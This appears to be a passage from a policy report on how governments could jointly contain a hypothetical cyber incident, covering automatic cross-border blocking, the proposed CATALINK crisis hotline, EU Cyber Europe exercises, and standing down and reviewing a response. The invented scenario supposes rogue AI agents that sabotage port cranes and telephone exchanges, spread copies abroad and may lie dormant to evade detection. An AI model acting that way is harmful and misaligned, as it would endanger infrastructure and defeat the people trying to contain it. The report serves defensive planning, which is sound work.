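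Political leaders find it harder to keep control when automatic measures cross borders. If Chinese systems automatically blocked all traffic from the American cloud company, American firms in China would lose service and might report that Beijing had retaliated. An American countermeasure could then provoke another Chinese one before a minister in either country had read a report. Each automatic measure that affects another country should trigger a standard notice that the measure is automatic and temporary, with the name of an official who can reverse it.

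Automatic alerts are safer if they contain only addresses, times and observed effects. A person should confirm each alert soon after it goes out, and only a person should write about intent. With these limits, ministers would give up little control by approving isolation and technical alerts in advance. They should not pre-approve accusations, retaliation or intrusions into machines abroad, because acting faster would gain little and a mistake could start a conflict.

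### When the internet is down

The scenario assumes that everyone can still make calls and send messages. Agents that can stop cranes might also disable a telephone exchange, and intruders inside a ministry's network could read its emails about the response.

A separate network does not necessarily solve the problem. At 2:42 a.m. on 22 February 2024, an engineer at the American telephone company AT&T made a change to its network. The resulting outage, which did not involve an attack, affected more than 125 million devices and blocked over 25,000 attempts to reach the emergency services (DeVoe, 2026, *Communications*). FirstNet, the American network for police, firefighters and other emergency workers, also went down for more than two hours. AT&T did not formally notify FirstNet's customers for three hours.

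The Institute for Security and Technology, a non-profit American think tank, has developed a proposal for CATALINK, a last-resort hotline between the leaders of nuclear-armed states. It would supplement existing hotlines. *Last Chance* (2020), by the Nautilus Institute, Stanley Center and Technology for Global Security, describes the original design. A leader's staff would type a short message on a very simple computer called a Puck, which would encrypt it. The message would then travel over a network with many possible routes, including radio, satellites and fibre-optic cables.

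The preferred form is a mesh network, in which each device passes messages to others nearby, so a message can take another path if one device fails. Steins (2025) notes in *Strengthening Nuclear Crisis Communications*, a summary of a technical workshop, that such networks helped emergency workers in lower Manhattan after the attacks of 11 September 2001 disabled the main infrastructure. Crossing an ocean is much harder than crossing part of a city, and the designers suggest relays on ships and aircraft.

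Rival governments would need to trust the equipment, so the designs of the Puck's hardware and software would be public for each government's experts to inspect. Each government could also have its processors made by a manufacturer it trusts. Officials would exchange encryption keys in person. The workshop also recommended asking Russian and Chinese technicians for advice on the design, which could help persuade their governments that an American organisation had not hidden anything in it.

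Sending, delivering, translating and reading one message would take about ten minutes if the recipient was ready. Messages that both sides had translated in advance would be faster. Governments could prepare several for a cyber channel, such as "we are investigating", "please isolate the following addresses" and "this measure is automatic". Ten minutes is quick enough for most decisions between governments. The link could carry a short list of addresses but not an agent's logs, so technicians would need another way to exchange large files, even if only a disk sent by courier.

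CATALINK does not exist yet. The Institute for Security and Technology's *New Video Narrated by Rose Gottemoeller Spotlights “CATALINK”* (2025) still called it a blueprint in December 2025, and the institute held another workshop in Geneva in February 2026, according to its event notice. Governments that want a backup for cyber incidents do not have to wait for a network that can survive nuclear war, because satellite telephones from two operators, a radio link and printed contact lists would cover many failures. The *Last Chance* report suggests that a similar system could help an ordinary incident response team whose network and passwords an attacker had compromised.

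The EU's blueprint calls on member states to prepare for the loss of the internet and telephone networks. It also sets a target of agreeing on compatible secure communication tools by the end of 2027. Until then, officials in different countries may find during an attack that their secure systems cannot connect.

### What exercises have found

ENISA, the EU's cyber security agency, runs a large exercise called Cyber Europe every two years. In 2024 it simulated attacks on the energy sector. The exercise tested whether the technical network and CyCLONe had adequate ways to reach each other, how quickly those worked, and whether the information they exchanged was complete and on time. ENISA's *Cyber Europe 2024* concluded that countries needed to give more emphasis and resources to cross-border coordination within a sector. In the invented attack, that would mean Rotterdam's terminal warning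 other ports directly instead of waiting for two national teams to pass on the news.

The next exercise, on 10 and 11 June 2026, came close to the scenario. Some 5,000 experts responded to simulated attacks on railways and shipping, according to the European Commission's *EU-wide cyber exercise tests response to attacks on rail and maritime networks* (2026). The exercise was the first EU-wide test of the new blueprint. Cyprus's Digital Security Authority (2026) reported that Cyprus, which then held the Council presidency, led CyCLONe, and that the technical problems included attacks on port management systems. Participants also practised requesting help from the Cybersecurity Reserve for the first time.

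ENISA deferred its findings to later reports, according to Digital Watch's *Cyber Europe 2026 tests EU response to large-scale cyber crises*. Many people have now practised the procedures, but the number of participants is weak evidence of how well those procedures work.

The participants in Cyber Europe are also all on the same side. The blueprint suggests further exercises with NATO, Ukraine, Moldova, the Western Balkans and other friendly countries, but none of these would test whether an official believes a message from a rival. American and Chinese officials talked through an imaginary cyber crime together before the end of 2016, so a joint exercise between rivals is possible. The invented attack would suit such an exercise, because every government in it has something to gain from the others and none has to play the culprit.

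The organisers should make some things go wrong without warning the players, because an exercise in which every call gets through would miss the failures that matter most. They could switch off email after two hours, give one country a wrong address, or make the only person who can approve a message unavailable.

### Standing down and reviewing the response

Under China's emergency plan, whoever starts a response also ends it, which is sensible within one country. In a joint response, each government should also tell the others before it stops, because they may be relying on its monitoring. If the United States ended its response on Wednesday while the copies in Malaysia were still active, the Dutch might lose the help of the analyst who could recognise them.

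The governments in the scenario could agree to stand down once nobody has seen new activity for 72 hours, the known machines are isolated and the evidence is preserved. An agent could stay dormant for longer, so the technical teams should keep searching for its traces after the daily calls end. Officials also need to undo the emergency measures. The cloud company restores service to innocent customers, national teams remove outdated blocks, and each government confirms that its promise not to make accusations has expired.

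Domestic reviews of incidents have different purposes. In the EU, ENISA can examine the causes of an incident and the response to it, but only if the member state concerned approves. After an especially serious incident in China, a central investigation team establishes the cause, the losses and who was responsible, and officials can use its conclusions to punish people. A Chinese port manager who expects such an investigation may hesitate to admit to a foreign government that no one read a warning.

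A joint review should begin with a shared timeline of sightings, warnings, requests and responses, and leave blame to national inquiries. In the hypothetical case, the timeline might show that Washington knew about Ningbo for three hours before it sent the address list, and that the company waited two hours for a signature. The governments could then allow duty officers to send address lists without approval, name the official who signs containment requests, and replay the incident as an exercise six months later.
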